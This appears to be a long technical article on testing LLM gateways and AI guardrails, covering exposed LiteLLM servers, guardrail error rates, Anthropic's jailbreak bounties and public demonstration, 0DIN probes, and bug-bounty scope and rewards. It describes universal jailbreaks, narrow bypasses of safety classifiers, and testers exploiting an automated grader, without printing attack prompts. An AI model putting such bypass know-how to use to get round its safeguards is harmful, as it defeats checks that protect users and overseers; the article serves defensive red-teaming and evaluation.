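In February 2026, Wiz scanned 3,074 LiteLLM gateways that anyone could reach over the internet. Expert Insights reports that 294 of them, or 9.6%, accepted the example master key from LiteLLM's documentation. Of these, 191 required no authentication, so they would presumably have accepted any key. The other 103 required a key, but their operators had never replaced the example. Consistent with this, Corgea, a security company, describes the 294 as gateways that either accepted the example key or required none.

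The scan covered only gateways open to the internet, so the 9.6% can't be applied to the many that organisations keep on internal networks. Some of the 294 may also have been abandoned experiments that held no valuable keys. Even so, anyone who found one of these servers could have used it with administrator rights, without needing any skill.

A code review would not have found these servers, because a gateway that accepts the master key its operator has set is working correctly, even if that key is the example from the manual. A reviewer can notice that the documentation contains a usable key and warn that people will copy it, but finding out whether an operator has done so requires testing the running server.

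Weak installations also make defects in the code more dangerous. Exploiting the guardrail flaw that Wiz described required administrator access, but on a server with the example key and a version older than 1.82.0, a stranger could take control with a single request. Attackers looked for this combination. Zenity Labs' *Threat Actors Are Trying to use LiteLLM's Guardrail Tester* reports that Zenity's decoy servers recorded 569 attempts to exploit the guardrail-testing function between 15 April and 24 May, all of which included a guess at the master key.

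LiteLLM's own staff made a comparable mistake. On 21 October 2026 an attacker published a malicious version of LiteLLM through the company's release system. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026) reported that the company at first suspected a recently patched vulnerability in its software. The company later found a simpler cause, according to The Vanguard USA's *How one unrevoked key let attackers poison LiteLLM*. In May, someone had put a configuration file in a public repository. The file contained the master key to the company's experimental platform for AI agents. Staff noticed and marked the key for cancellation, but nobody cancelled it. In October the attacker used the key to enter the platform and found a credential there that gave them full control of LiteLLM's repositories.

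A test that takes seconds would have shown that the old key still worked. An operator can run this and several similar tests on each of their own servers:

- Send a request with no key, one with the documented example key and one with a cancelled key. All three should fail.
- Try to reach the administrative functions from outside the organisation's network.
- Try a few forbidden actions with a key from each role.
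- Check which version the server is running, rather than which version the installation instructions specify.
- Send a request containing a made-up credential and search the logs for it.

Outside testers need the operator's permission for these checks, even if the maintainer has invited them to test the software.

Safe defaults prevent many of these failures because they protect operators who change nothing. A gateway could create a long random master key when it first starts, refuse to run with the example key, and refuse connections from the internet until someone sets up authentication. LiteLLM instead printed a working example key in its documentation, including the configuration sample in *Enterprise Features*. Wiz said in September that standard installations still came with this key. By November, the start command in Releasebot's *liteLLM Release Notes* (2026) had a placeholder for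 the operator to replace with a long random key. This removes one usable key from the instructions, but it doesn't protect servers that already run with the example key.

LiteLLM has made other defaults stricter. According to its release notes, *v1.101.0rc1*, a test version of a September release, requires passwords of at least 12 characters. It also stops users without special permission from seeing a list of every agent and document store on the gateway. Such changes can interrupt work that relied on the old behaviour, so LiteLLM lets operators relax the password rules.

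An upgrade can also give people more privileges. From the same version on, when a company's login system lists several roles for one person, LiteLLM grants the most powerful one at that person's next login. The notes warn operators to check this before upgrading, because some login systems put unrelated groups in the same list. If one of those groups matches an administrator role, an ordinary employee could become a gateway administrator by logging in.

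## Testing the guardrail

Testing a gateway's code produces a list of defects to fix, whereas testing a guardrail measures how often it passes unsafe texts and how often it refuses harmless ones. Neither error rate means much alone, since a guardrail can avoid passing any unsafe text by blocking everything.

### Deciding what to block

The tester starts by writing down what the guardrail should block and what it should allow. Suppose an organisation wants to stop employees from sending customers' card numbers to an outside model provider. The rule has to specify whether the last four digits or an expired card count, and how to treat order numbers that look like card numbers. Otherwise, two testers could disagree about whether the same result was an error.

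Rules are harder to write when the same request can serve good or bad ends. Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests to Claude Fable 5, a model it released in June 2026, into four categories. The guardrail should block prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware, and high-risk uses, such as breaking into a network, which security professionals also do legitimately. It should allow harmless work such as debugging. The fourth category is low-risk uses, such as looking for vulnerabilities that other tools can already find. Anthropic expects to allow many of these but blocks a large fraction as a "safety margin", so that fewer dangerous requests slip through. Testers need to know about this margin because getting a low-risk request through it is a much less serious bypass than getting help with ransomware.

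Anthropic also uses written rules to train its Constitutional Classifiers, guardrails that check the prompts and answers of its Claude models. A language model uses the rules to write thousands of examples of permitted and forbidden text, and the classifiers learn from them. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) concluded in *Constitutional Classifiers* that listing what to permit was essential for limiting false alarms.

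### Choosing the test sets

The harmful set should contain both plain and disguised examples, in every language that the organisation's staff and customers use. Testers can use public collections to compare products. IBM Research's *IBM’s safety checkers top a new AI benchmark* describes GuardBench, which researchers at the European Commission assembled from 40 datasets, with tests in English, French, German, Italian and Spanish. But a developer may already have trained a guardrail on a public collection. To avoid this, Sharma and colleagues built a separate set of 5,681 attacks that used disguises absent from the training data.

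The harmless set should include ordinary traffic and inputs that closely resemble what the guardrail should catch, such as order numbers and telephone numbers in the card example. An average over ordinary traffic can hide that some users are wrongly flagged more often than others. When Sharma and colleagues tested a guardrail against chemical-weapons questions, refusals rose more noticeably for people asking harmless chemistry questions than for everyone else.

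An operator can also run the guardrail on live traffic without letting it block anything. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes a month-long test of this kind, in which a later version of Anthropic's guardrail would have refused 0.05% of requests. The chief executive of OpenGuardrails told Help Net Security that its customers start with a one-week trial covering only high-risk categories such as self-harm and violence. Each department then uses the results to adjust its thresholds.

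The tester should adjust the guardrail on one set of exchanges and report its performance on another. Cunningham and colleagues tested on about 7,000 exchanges from people whose attacks they had never used for training, but they also used those exchanges to choose how to weight the two classifiers they combined. This probably inflates the combined result a little, though equal weights did nearly as well.

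### Measuring the two rates

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports attack success and refusal rates for an early usable version of its guardrail. Of 10,000 machine-generated attacks, 86% succeeded against Claude alone and 4.4% against Claude with the guardrail. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, the guardrail raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. Anthropic noted that the increase was not statistically significant, but that doesn't mean it was zero. On a service with a million conversations a day, an increase of that size would mean 3,800 more refusals a day.

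Two guardrails can be compared fairly only at the same refusal rate. Cunningham and colleagues therefore set the thresholds of several versions so that each refused 0.1% of a public collection of conversations. The new design accounts for little of the large improvement they reported, from the 0.38% refusal rate in Sharma and colleagues' paper to 0.05% for their own final version. With its thresholds reset, a version of the older design refused only 0.073% of live traffic.

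Even a guardrail that wrongly blocks a small share of harmless requests can produce mostly false alarms, because unsafe requests are rare. Suppose 100 of an organisation's 100,000 daily requests contain a card number, and the guardrail catches 99 of them but wrongly blocks 1% of the rest. It will block about 1,000 harmless requests, or about ten for every card number it catches. Apu Pavithran, who runs the software company Hexnode, warned in a Help Net Security article that administrators who get too many alerts quickly tire of them.

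### What a clean result means

Suppose the tester sends 300 texts with invented card numbers and the guardrail blocks them all. The true pass rate could still be above zero. If it is *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of 300 blocks in a row is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. Setting this chance to 5% gives an upper bound on the pass rate:

(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/300 = 1%

If nothing gets through in a large number of trials *n*, the 95% upper bound on the pass rate is about 3/*n*. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. If the pass rate were above 1%, a clean run of 300 trials would happen less than one time in 20.

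If 300 trials produce no bypass, the tester can be 95% confident that the guardrail lets through at most about 1% of card numbers. If employees paste in 10,000 card numbers a day, a 1% pass rate would still send 100 of them to the provider. Lowering the bound to one a day would take 30,000 trials without a bypass. A single bypass in the 300 trials would raise the bound to about 1.6%.

The calculation is reasonable for this purpose because the employees aren't trying to beat the guardrail. The test texts still have to resemble what employees send. If the tester uses the same sentence 300 times with different numbers, the result is weak evidence of how the guardrail handles card numbers in a forwarded email or a table.

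The bound on the success rate from a test where the guardrail blocks all 300 fixed attacks doesn't apply to attackers who learn from each refusal, because their attempts are neither independent nor drawn from the tester's collection. Once they find a bypass, they can reuse it, and nearly all of their later attempts may succeed.

### Letting testers adapt

As Cunningham and colleagues note, attackers typically find new ways past defences that used to work. A useful test therefore needs testers who can change their approach after each refusal. They should know how the guardrail works, get quick feedback and have enough time to act on it. The maintainer should leave the guardrail unchanged during the test, or the results will mix data from several versions.

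Anthropic described the design of its guardrail to participants in its first bounty. After each submission, it told them which answers had counted and usually let them try once more. Real attackers would have to work out for themselves whether an answer was correct. But they can practise privately on a guardrail whose weights are public, so a test of an open guardrail should not rely on limiting the number of attempts.

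### Anthropic's bounties and public demonstration

Anthropic has published detailed figures from several rounds of outside testing, all on a closed guardrail. Testers could send text and see what came back, but they could not inspect the trained classifiers or run their own copies.

Anthropic ran its first bounty for the classifiers through HackerOne, a company that manages bounties for other organisations. It mainly wanted testers to find a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets detailed answers to nearly every forbidden question in a field. The questions were about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Sharma and colleagues report that Anthropic invited 405 of 800 applicants, and about 183 of those invited took an active part. They estimate that the testers worked for 4,720 hours, with a plausible range of 3,242 to 7,417. The testers submitted 113 reports and received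 $95,000, including a few thousand dollars for answering surveys.

No report contained answers to all ten questions with even half the detail of an unguarded model's answers. A mistake in the surrounding software made one report appear to meet that standard, because it let up to 128 more tokens reach the tester after the guardrail had flagged the answer. Testing the classifier alone would have missed this mistake, so an operator should test a guardrail through the gateway that will run it.

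The guardrail in this bounty also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, so Anthropic could not have offered it to customers. The result shows that a very strict guardrail can withstand two months of testing.

Anthropic then opened a demonstration to the public from 3 to 10 February 2025, with eight questions about chemical weapons. It attracted 339 participants, who spent about 3,700 hours on more than 300,000 chats. Nobody got answers to all eight questions in the first five days. Four participants or teams got all eight on the sixth and seventh days, one of them with a universal jailbreak. A second came close to a universal jailbreak, and the other two used several separate bypasses, according to HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*. Anthropic paid the four a total of $55,000.

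A maintainer who stopped the test after five days would have reported a clean result. However, Anthropic did not announce a prize until the third day, so participants may have tried less hard at first.

The public demonstration produced a universal jailbreak in fewer hours than the invited testers spent without finding one. This doesn't show that an open invitation works better, because the two groups faced different questions, the public had an automatic grader that gave immediate feedback, and the invited testers faced a guardrail that blocked almost half of all traffic.

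In May 2025, Anthropic offered invited testers up to $25,000 for a universal jailbreak of an unreleased version of its safety defences. Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* (2025) says participants then moved to a new programme for Claude Opus 4, but gives no results.

Cunningham and colleagues published figures for four versions of the guardrail. They counted a bypass as serious if, for more than five of eight questions, it got answers at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's.

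| Version | Attempts | Serious bypasses | Universal jailbreaks in the bounty | Time to find |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Separate checks on the prompt and the answer** | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 27 hours on average for the universal ones |
| **One check on the whole exchange** | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 100 hours for the universal one |
| **A cheap check, then a stronger one if needed** | 569,000 | 5 | 0 | 33 hours on average for the serious ones |
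| **The final version, meant for general use** | 198,000 | 1 | 0 | 30 hours for the serious one |

Testers spent about 1,736 hours on the final version. Cunningham and colleagues call it the most robust of the four because it had the fewest serious bypasses per attempt, but there were too few bypasses to establish this. If the final version were as easy to bypass as the one before it, testers would average about 1.7 serious bypasses in 198,000 attempts and would find one or none about 48% of the time. Even at the oldest version's rate, they would find one or none about 12% of the time. These calculations treat the attempts as independent, so the real uncertainty is probably greater.

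Experts working outside the bounty also found universal jailbreaks for the third version that the bounty missed, although they needed substantial effort and automated tools. A bounty limited to a certain group and number of hours can't rule out success by people with more skill or better tools.

Anthropic runs an ongoing programme that pays up to $35,000 for each new universal jailbreak. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) requires participants to sign a non-disclosure agreement and bars them from publishing a bypass without permission, even after Anthropic has fixed it. These terms keep effective attacks private but also prevent maintainers of other guardrails from learning from them.

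Before releasing Fable 5, Anthropic ran another external bounty, which found no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours, according to ITPro's *Anthropic just launched Claude Fable 5*. Three days after the release, the US government imposed export controls because it had learned of a narrower bypass. Researchers at Amazon had got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to produce code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic suspended access for everyone until 1 July.

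Anthropic argues in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that the bypass reached only into its safety margin, since less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities. The bounty's result is compatible with Amazon's discovery because a guardrail can withstand every attempt at a universal jailbreak and still have narrow bypasses. A maintainer should therefore state whether a test looked for universal jailbreaks, narrow bypasses, or both.

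### Bounties on open guardrails

IBM Research's *IBM further strengthens Granite for enterprise deployment with HackerOne* describes a bounty of up to $100,000 in total for attacks on IBM's Granite language models. Testers had to get past Granite Guardian, IBM's openly licensed guardrail, because IBM wanted to find attacks that would work on the setup it recommends to customers. HackerOne selected the testers, so the bounty was not open to the public.

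IBM Research said that attacks from HarmBench, a standard test framework, succeeded only 0.03% of the time against a Granite model with the guardrail. This figure measures the model and the guardrail together, so it doesn't show how many attacks Guardian would stop in front of a weaker model. It also doesn't show how well either would resist people who adapt their attacks. The bounty could help answer that question, but IBM's and HackerOne's announcements give only its terms, with no figures for hours, payouts or successful attacks, so they don't show whether paid testers find more when they can run the guardrail themselves.

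OpenGuardrails' chief executive told Help Net Security that the company's staff look for new attacks and that it learns of others from customers of its hosted service. He did not mention a bounty, though the project's developers expect outside researchers to help strengthen its defences.

### Grading the results

A bounty needs a way to judge whether each answer that got past the guardrail was harmful. In Anthropic's first bounty, a language model compared each answer with a checklist of details taken from an unguarded model's answers. Sharma and colleagues found that many of the highest-scoring reports had exploited the checklist more than the guardrail. Some testers reworded a question until it seemed harmless, and others obtained very long answers that happened to match many items on the checklist.

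The automatic grader also made mistakes in the public demonstration. It refused to grade about 1% of submissions overall and 10% of those for one question. Anthropic estimated that rerunning the grader would have changed the outcome for 0.26% of all submissions.

People should check every apparent bypass and a sample of the attempts the automated grader marked as failures. Ideally, two people grade each answer separately without knowing which version of the guardrail was running. If they often disagree, the written grading rules probably need to be clearer.

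It also matters who judges whether a bypass succeeded. SecurityWeek reported that Anthropic rejected a researcher's claim to have bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. The company determined that some of the examples had not come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general information that was already public. Outsiders could not run the closed guardrail to check either account. With an open guardrail, anyone with the text, version and settings could at least check whether the text got through, though people might still disagree about how harmful it was.

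Anthropic has drafted a scale from 0 to 4 for bypasses related to cybersecurity. A bypass scores higher if it gives attackers more than their existing tools do, works for more tasks, takes less effort to use, or is easier to find. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a notorious vulnerability. A bypass that led a model to find it in December 2021, before any other tool could, would have been severe. The same bypass would score 0 today because every scanner detects the flaw. Graders should therefore record when they judged a bypass and which other tools they compared it with.

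### Keeping bypasses as regression tests

Each confirmed bypass should become a regression test, which the maintainer runs on every new version to check that the flaw hasn't returned. The maintainer should save the exact text of the bypass, along with the guardrail's version and settings. They should also add variations of the text, to check that a fix covers more than one wording, and harmless texts that look similar, to check that the fix hasn't caused new false alarms.

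Anthropic's response to Amazon's report shows why the harmless texts are necessary. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Measuring only the pass rate would have missed the increase in false positives.

0DIN, Mozilla's AI security team, turns bounty findings into tests that other organisations can run. It pays researchers for valid new ways to bypass AI models' safeguards. According to 0DIN's *The AI security community needs better tools. Here's ours*, staff review each submission, classify it by type of attack and, where appropriate, turn it into a probe, a reusable test that software can send to any model or AI application.

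In March 2026, 0DIN open-sourced the scanner that runs these probes. The scanner is built on NVIDIA's testing tool garak. An operator can point it at an assistant, see what share of the attacks succeed and repeat the scan after changing the model or its instructions. Scanning the assistant with the guardrail off and then on shows how many attacks the guardrail stops. The operator still needs a separate set of harmless requests to measure refusals.

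The public scanner contains only a small part of what the bounty has found. Mozilla's *0DIN is open-sourcing AI security and the hard-earned knowledge behind it* lists 179 community probes in 35 families and six more drawn only from the bounty library. Paying customers get nearly 500 probes based on findings 0DIN has not yet disclosed. Mozilla plans to publish more over time. The delay gives model developers a chance to respond before everyone has a working test, but operators who use the free scanner can't test for the newest attacks.

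Publishing probes creates another problem, because a developer can train a guardrail on them. The guardrail may then block every published attack but miss slight variations. A maintainer can also cause this unintentionally by fixing only the failures found in the weekly scan, which gradually tunes the guardrail to the scanner.

Old attacks can also make a new guardrail look better than it is. Sharma and colleagues replayed a sample of attacks from the first bounty against an improved guardrail, and fewer succeeded than against the version the testers had faced. They cautioned that the result might not be representative, because the testers had not designed those attacks for the new version.

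A maintainer can detect this kind of tuning by keeping some confirmed bypasses out of both the training data and the published tests. If 1% of the published attacks get through but 15% of comparable hidden ones do, the guardrail has probably been fitted to the published set. IBM planned to generate training data from the attacks its bounty uncovered, so it would need to set some aside before training. 0DIN's undisclosed probes could also serve as a hidden set, as long as the guardrail's developer doesn't have the paid edition. A hidden set becomes less useful if the maintainer keeps adjusting the guardrail in response to its results, so outside testers need to keep supplying new bypasses.

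## Setting the scope and rewards of a bug bounty

Before outside testers start work, they need to know which flaws a maintainer will accept, what they may do to find them and how much they could earn. A bounty's rules set these terms, and so influence which parts of the software testers choose to attack.

LiteLLM launched its bug bounty in April 2026, after the compromised releases in March. In *Security Update*, chief executive Dholakia and chief technology officer Jaffer explained that the project needed more people outside the company to look at it. They had also hired a security company, Veria Labs, to audit the gateway.

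### What LiteLLM pays for

LiteLLM's *Data Privacy and Security* sorts vulnerabilities mainly by how the attacker gets in:

| Class | Example | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| **Supply-chain attack** | Tampering with the packages that users download | $1,500 to $3,000 |
| **Access without an account** | A stranger reads keys stored on a gateway | $500 to $1,500 |
| **Abuse of an account** | An ordinary user becomes an administrator | Nothing, though LiteLLM encourages reports |
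| **Minor flaws** | A small leak of information | Nothing |

A report must include clear steps for reproducing the flaw, and the tester must not involve anyone else's systems or accounts. LiteLLM also excludes attacks that depend on an operator's mistake during setup, such as never setting a master key, so a tester would earn nothing for reporting the exposed gateways that Wiz found in February. The exclusion is understandable because LiteLLM can't reconfigure its customers' servers, but it also gives testers no reason to report unsafe defaults, which LiteLLM can change.

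The ownership rule works well for the gateway's code, because anyone can attack a private copy, but it hinders testing for supply-chain attacks, the best-paid class, because the release system belongs to LiteLLM. A tester can read the public build files and report a weakness but can't try it out. Someone who noticed the key that LiteLLM's staff exposed in May could have reported it, but could not have logged in to check that it still worked. A maintainer who wants these reports could give testers a copy of the release system to attack, or promise to confirm the reports itself.

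### Flaws that need an account

LiteLLM's distinction between strangers and account holders is easy to apply. LiteLLM's bounty has led to at least one serious finding, CVE-2026-42208, a vulnerability that could let someone with no account read the gateway's database.

Other flaws of the kind the bounty pays for have since become public. Intruder, a company that tracks new vulnerabilities, lists one with a severity score of 9.5 that could give strangers access to LiteLLM's management functions under specific conditions. *PYSEC-2026-3479* (2026), an entry in OSV's public database of flaws in open-source software, describes another, scored 8.8, that let a stranger start an authenticated session with the gateway's tool connections.

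However, some flaws that need an account are about as serious. CVE-2026-35029, which let any user change the gateway's configuration, scores 8.7 in OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2597* (2026). The two OSV entries use the same version of the scoring system and differ by a tenth of a point, but only the flaw that needs no account is in a class eligible for a reward. GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Litellm package* lists a flaw that could expose providers' keys and database credentials to anyone with a valid key. Obsidian and STAR Labs built chains that started from ordinary accounts and gave them control of the whole server, but LiteLLM's bounty would have paid nothing for those chains.

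Dholakia and Jaffer already knew of two high-severity flaws that required a valid key when they set the bounty's terms. The post that announced the bounty also disclosed both flaws. One was CVE-2026-35029. The other let any user obtain the stored hash of another user's password and log in with it directly.

A bug bounty has reasons to prioritize flaws that attackers can exploit without an account. These flaws endanger every gateway an attacker can reach, while a flaw that requires a key endangers only gateways for which the attacker has obtained one. Permission errors are also common in software with many roles, so paying for all of them could exhaust a small budget.

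An organisation that runs a gateway gives keys to every application and often to many employees. If a flaw lets someone with an ordinary key take control of the server, the limits on what a stolen key can do no longer work. LiteLLM offers no bounty for finding such flaws.

Check Point and Obsidian reported flaws of this kind anyway, but both are security companies, and publishing a discovery advertises their services. A freelancer who depends on rewards would do better to look elsewhere.

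In April, Dholakia and Jaffer said they planned to expand the bounty in the coming months. LiteLLM repeated the original terms in a later post about a flaw in the tool connections that required a valid key to exploit, though it may have widened them since. It could widen the terms cheaply by adding one paid class for flaws that let an ordinary user take over a server or read other people's keys under default settings, while leaving minor permission errors unpaid.

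### Proof and duplicate reports

Maintainers have to decide how much proof to demand. LiteLLM asks for steps that its developers can follow. Anthropic allows researchers to do only the minimum needed to show that a vulnerability exists, and tells them not to copy or delete data, according to CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*. Entrants in a hacking contest must show a complete attack that works on stage. Stricter demands reduce mistaken reports, but they also discourage testers who have found a real defect and don't have time to build an attack around it.

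The rules should also cover duplicate reports. If two testers find the same flaw independently, the maintainer can pay only the first, split the reward, or give the second a smaller sum. Paying only the first saves money and encourages quick reporting, but the second tester may have done just as much work and has to trust the maintainer's claim that someone else reported the flaw first. The maintainer can support that claim by giving the date of the earlier report and later crediting both testers in the advisory.

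It isn't always obvious whether two reports concern the same flaw. One of the permission flaws in Obsidian's chain appeared in several LiteLLM functions, so a tester could have sent a separate report for each. *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (Wang, Banchio and colleagues, 2025) reports that Google's reviewers treat bugs as duplicates if they have the same underlying cause. A maintainer could pay once for each underlying problem and add a bonus for finding the other places it occurs. The tester would then have a reason to look for them all, and the maintainer would be less likely to release an incomplete fix.

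### When testers may publish

Guardrails AI (2024) asks researchers to keep a flaw private until the company has dealt with it. The company then arranges a joint announcement and credits the researcher. The policy sets no deadline for the fix, so a researcher who follows it could wait indefinitely.

In its terms for ordinary vulnerabilities, Anthropic supports researchers' right to publish and asks them to coordinate the timing. Its jailbreak bounty, however, bars publication without permission.

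Publication is part of the reward for testers who want to build a reputation, so a maintainer who restricts it may have to pay more. 0DIN's *AI Bug Bounty* promises to pay researchers before publication.

### Safe harbour for good-faith testers

Harmless testing can still break a hacking law or a company's terms of service. A safe harbour is an organisation's promise not to take legal action against people who test its systems in good faith.

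In 2022, the US Department of Justice announced that it would no longer prosecute good-faith security research under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking law. Ilona Cohen, HackerOne's chief legal and policy officer, told CyberScoop that the policy "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research". Someone who persuades a chatbot to give dangerous advice may have broken the provider's terms without exploiting a security flaw in the usual sense. In February 2025, Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* found that no major foundation model developer offered comprehensive protection for outside evaluators.

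HackerOne (2026) introduced a safe harbour for AI research on 20 January. An organisation that adopts it promises to:

- treat good-faith AI research as authorised and take no legal action over it;
- grant limited exemptions from terms of service that would restrict the testing;
- support the researcher if someone else brings a claim over authorised work.

HackerOne's AI safe harbour covers attempts to bypass a model's safeguards or produce unintended outputs. Its older safe harbour, from 2022, covers conventional software. According to HackerOne's guidance, new programmes get the older one by default but have to switch on the AI one. A project that offers a gateway and a guardrail would need both safe harbours. Neither adds systems to the bounty's scope.

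HackerOne defines good-faith security research as work done solely to test, investigate or correct a flaw, in a way designed to avoid harm, with the results used mainly to improve security. This definition excludes extortion. HackerOne also advises organisations against making protection depend on accepting a particular set of terms, deciding alone whether someone acted in good faith, or withdrawing protection afterwards.

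Maintainers differ in how much protection they promise researchers. Guardrails AI protects researchers who report responsibly "in line with this disclosure policy", so a tester who breaks a minor rule might lose the protection. GitHub promises not to pursue accidental or good-faith violations of its policy. LiteLLM's reporting guidelines set conditions for payment but contain no promise about legal action.

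A safe harbour applies only to systems that the adopting organisation owns or controls, so a gateway's safe harbour doesn't cover third-party models that the gateway connects to. Suppose a tester runs a private copy of LiteLLM and sends forbidden prompts through it to an OpenAI model. LiteLLM can't give permission on OpenAI's behalf, and OpenAI might close the tester's account. The tester can avoid this by connecting the gateway to a dummy model that returns prepared answers. This is enough to test permissions and whether the guardrail blocks a text, but it can't show how a real model would respond.

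The same limit applies to customers' servers, so the rules should state plainly that an invitation to attack LiteLLM doesn't cover every LiteLLM gateway on the internet.

### How much a tester can expect to earn

0DIN bases its rewards on what a flaw lets an attacker do and how widely the attack works. It pays $500 for a single prompt that gets unsafe output from a standard model, and $2,500 for certain more elaborate attacks or for an attack that works on models from different providers. A flaw that lets an attacker steal training data or other sensitive material earns $5,000. The top reward, $15,000, is for flaws that allow attacks such as running programs on a server or stealing another customer's data.

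Google, which develops the Gemini models, bases its rewards on the system affected and the type of vulnerability. Its reviewers then adjust the amount for the quality of the report and how easily an attacker could exploit the flaw. Since July 2024, its main programme has offered up to $101,010 for vulnerabilities in the systems with the widest impact.

A tester deciding whether to take part can compare the likely reward with the cost of the work. If *p* is the chance of success, *R* the reward, *h* the hours needed and *w* the value of an hour, the work pays for itself when

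*p* × *R* ≥ *h* × *w*

Suppose a tester spends 100 hours on a chain of flaws and values each hour at $100, so the work costs $10,000. The tester would lose $7,000 on a $3,000 reward even if success were certain, but would break even on average on a $40,000 reward with a 25% chance of success.

LiteLLM actually pays the $3,000 in this example only for supply-chain attacks. It pays at most $1,500 for access without an account, which covers 15 hours of work if success is certain, or seven and a half if the chance is 50%. That may be enough for someone who stumbles on a flaw while using the software, but it won't fund a long search.

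If an AI coding assistant reduced the work from 100 hours to 20, the cost would fall to $2,000, and a $3,000 reward would break even at a 67% chance of success. But competitors can use the same assistant, so the chance that someone else reports the flaw first would probably rise.

### What a contest adds

The $40,000 in the example is a real prize. A contestant called k3vg3n won it at Pwn2Own Berlin in May 2026 by combining three bugs to take control of LiteLLM (Childs, 2026, *Pwn2Own Berlin 2026*). A team from Ikotas Labs also broke into LiteLLM at the contest, but received only $8,000 because its bugs were already known.

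Contestants started with an ordinary user's key, so LiteLLM's own bounty would probably have paid nothing for the winning exploit chain. The contest's organiser, the Zero Day Initiative, paid the prize, so a small open-source project can benefit from a reward it could not afford to offer.

A contest's main advantage is that it rewards a complete attack under fixed conditions. With a standing bounty, three people might each report a different modest defect, and the maintainer might not notice that together they give an attacker control of the server. A large prize gives one team a reason to find all three and combine them. The public demonstration also settles any argument about whether the attack works.

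Contests can pay for duplicate bugs, unlike a bounty that pays only the first reporter. At one contest, Ikotas Labs received a fifth of the full prize, and three entries against Anthropic's Claude Code earned $20,000 each despite using a known bug. Later entries can earn less even with new bugs. The first team to break into NVIDIA's Megatron Bridge received $20,000, and two later teams received $10,000 each.

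Partial payment makes a long project less risky, as the earlier example shows. Suppose a tester has a 50% chance of completing a LiteLLM chain and, if it works, a 50% chance that its bugs are already known. The expected prize is

0.5 × (0.5 × $40,000 + 0.5 × $8,000) = $12,000

The expected prize of $12,000 covers the $10,000 cost. Without payment for known bugs, the expected prize would be $10,000. But if the tester has a one-in-five chance of failing to get a place in the contest, the $12,000 falls to $9,600, which is less than the cost.

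Several teams could not register for the Berlin contest because its time slots were full, according to SecurityWeek's *Hackers Earn $1.3 Million at Pwn2Own Berlin 2026* (2026). Some then took their findings to the vendors, and others began publishing their exploits. STAR Labs failed to register its LiteLLM entry, although it came second overall with attacks on other products. Eight attempts by teams that did get a place failed on the day.

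A contest can also leave users exposed for longer, because contestants have a reason to keep their findings secret until the event. While STAR Labs was preparing its LiteLLM attacks, other researchers published one of the flaws it had found, so attackers could have found that flaw too. A standing bounty rewards people for reporting immediately.

The prizes are also expensive. Childs puts the final total at $1,298,250 for 47 new vulnerabilities, or about $27,600 each. Some of that money paid for attacks on heavily protected products such as VMware's server software, so the average doesn't show how much to pay for a gateway flaw.

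A maintainer could combine the two approaches by keeping a standing bounty and occasionally offering a much larger reward for a complete takeover from an ordinary account. A maintainer who coordinated the larger reward with a contest could accept entries from teams that didn't get a place in the contest, which would give those teams a better option than publishing an attack before a fix existed.

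### How testers respond to rewards

Studies of bug bounties suggest that the distribution of rewards matters as well as the total. *An Empirical Study of Vulnerability Rewards Programs* (Finifter, Akhawe and Wagner, 2013) compared three years of bounties for two web browsers. Google paid about $580,000 for 501 reports on Chrome, and Mozilla paid about $570,000 for 190 on Firefox.

Google paid between $500 and $10,000 depending on the flaw, while Mozilla paid a flat $3,000, according to Infopackets' *Google, Mozilla Save Cash with Bug Bounty Programs*. Google spent almost the same total as Mozilla but received more than two and a half times as many valid reports, paying an average of about $1,160 for each. Infopackets attributes Chrome's popularity with testers to the chance of a large reward. That is plausible, but the browsers also differed in design and in how many serious flaws they contained,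 so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the payment scheme.

The bounties accounted for 28% of the vulnerabilities in Chrome's security advisories and 24% of those in Firefox's. Each programme cost less than $200,000 a year, which Finifter and colleagues concluded compared favourably with hiring full-time researchers. However, Mozilla's total equals 190 payments of $3,000, so it appears to leave out the staff time needed to check reports and fix the flaws. Most people rewarded by either company received only one payment, and few could have made a living from bounties.

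A new bounty tends to attract a burst of reports that soon fades. Maillart and colleagues (2017), in *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?*, studied 35 programmes on HackerOne and attributed the decline to the falling chance of finding another bug. As the easy bugs run out, rewards would have to rise very quickly to make up for the extra work. A tester can often earn more by moving to a newly opened programme, where easy bugs remain.

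Maillart and colleagues found that existing programmes received fewer reports when new ones launched, although older programmes lost less. If a rival gateway opened a bounty, reports to LiteLLM might therefore fall even if LiteLLM's code were no safer. A maintainer can try to win testers back by adding new features to the scope or by raising rewards for the flaws that remain.

In July 2024, Google raised its maximum reward for vulnerabilities in its most important systems from $31,337 to $101,010, while rewards for the least important systems stayed the same. Wang and colleagues, most of whom work at Google, studied the effect of the increase by comparing the 18 months before it with the six months after.

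The programme received about 37% more bugs a month overall, but the evidence that the higher rewards caused this is weak. It is stronger for the most important systems, where reports rose by three a month. Reports that reviewers marked as exceptionally good rose from 1.5 to 4.7 a month. Two other Google programmes that kept their old rewards saw no significant change. Wang and colleagues still caution that something else happening at the same time may have contributed to the increases.

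Each additional bug cost Google roughly $17,000. Vulnerabilities rated high or critical rose from 9.9 to 15.3 a month, and the average payment for one rose from about $2,300 to about $7,600, so Google's monthly spending on them rose by about $93,000 for 5.45 more bugs. The cost per additional bug is far above the average payment because Google also paid more for bugs it would probably have received anyway. A maintainer with little money can limit this extra spending by raising rewards only for the kinds of flaws that are rarely reported.

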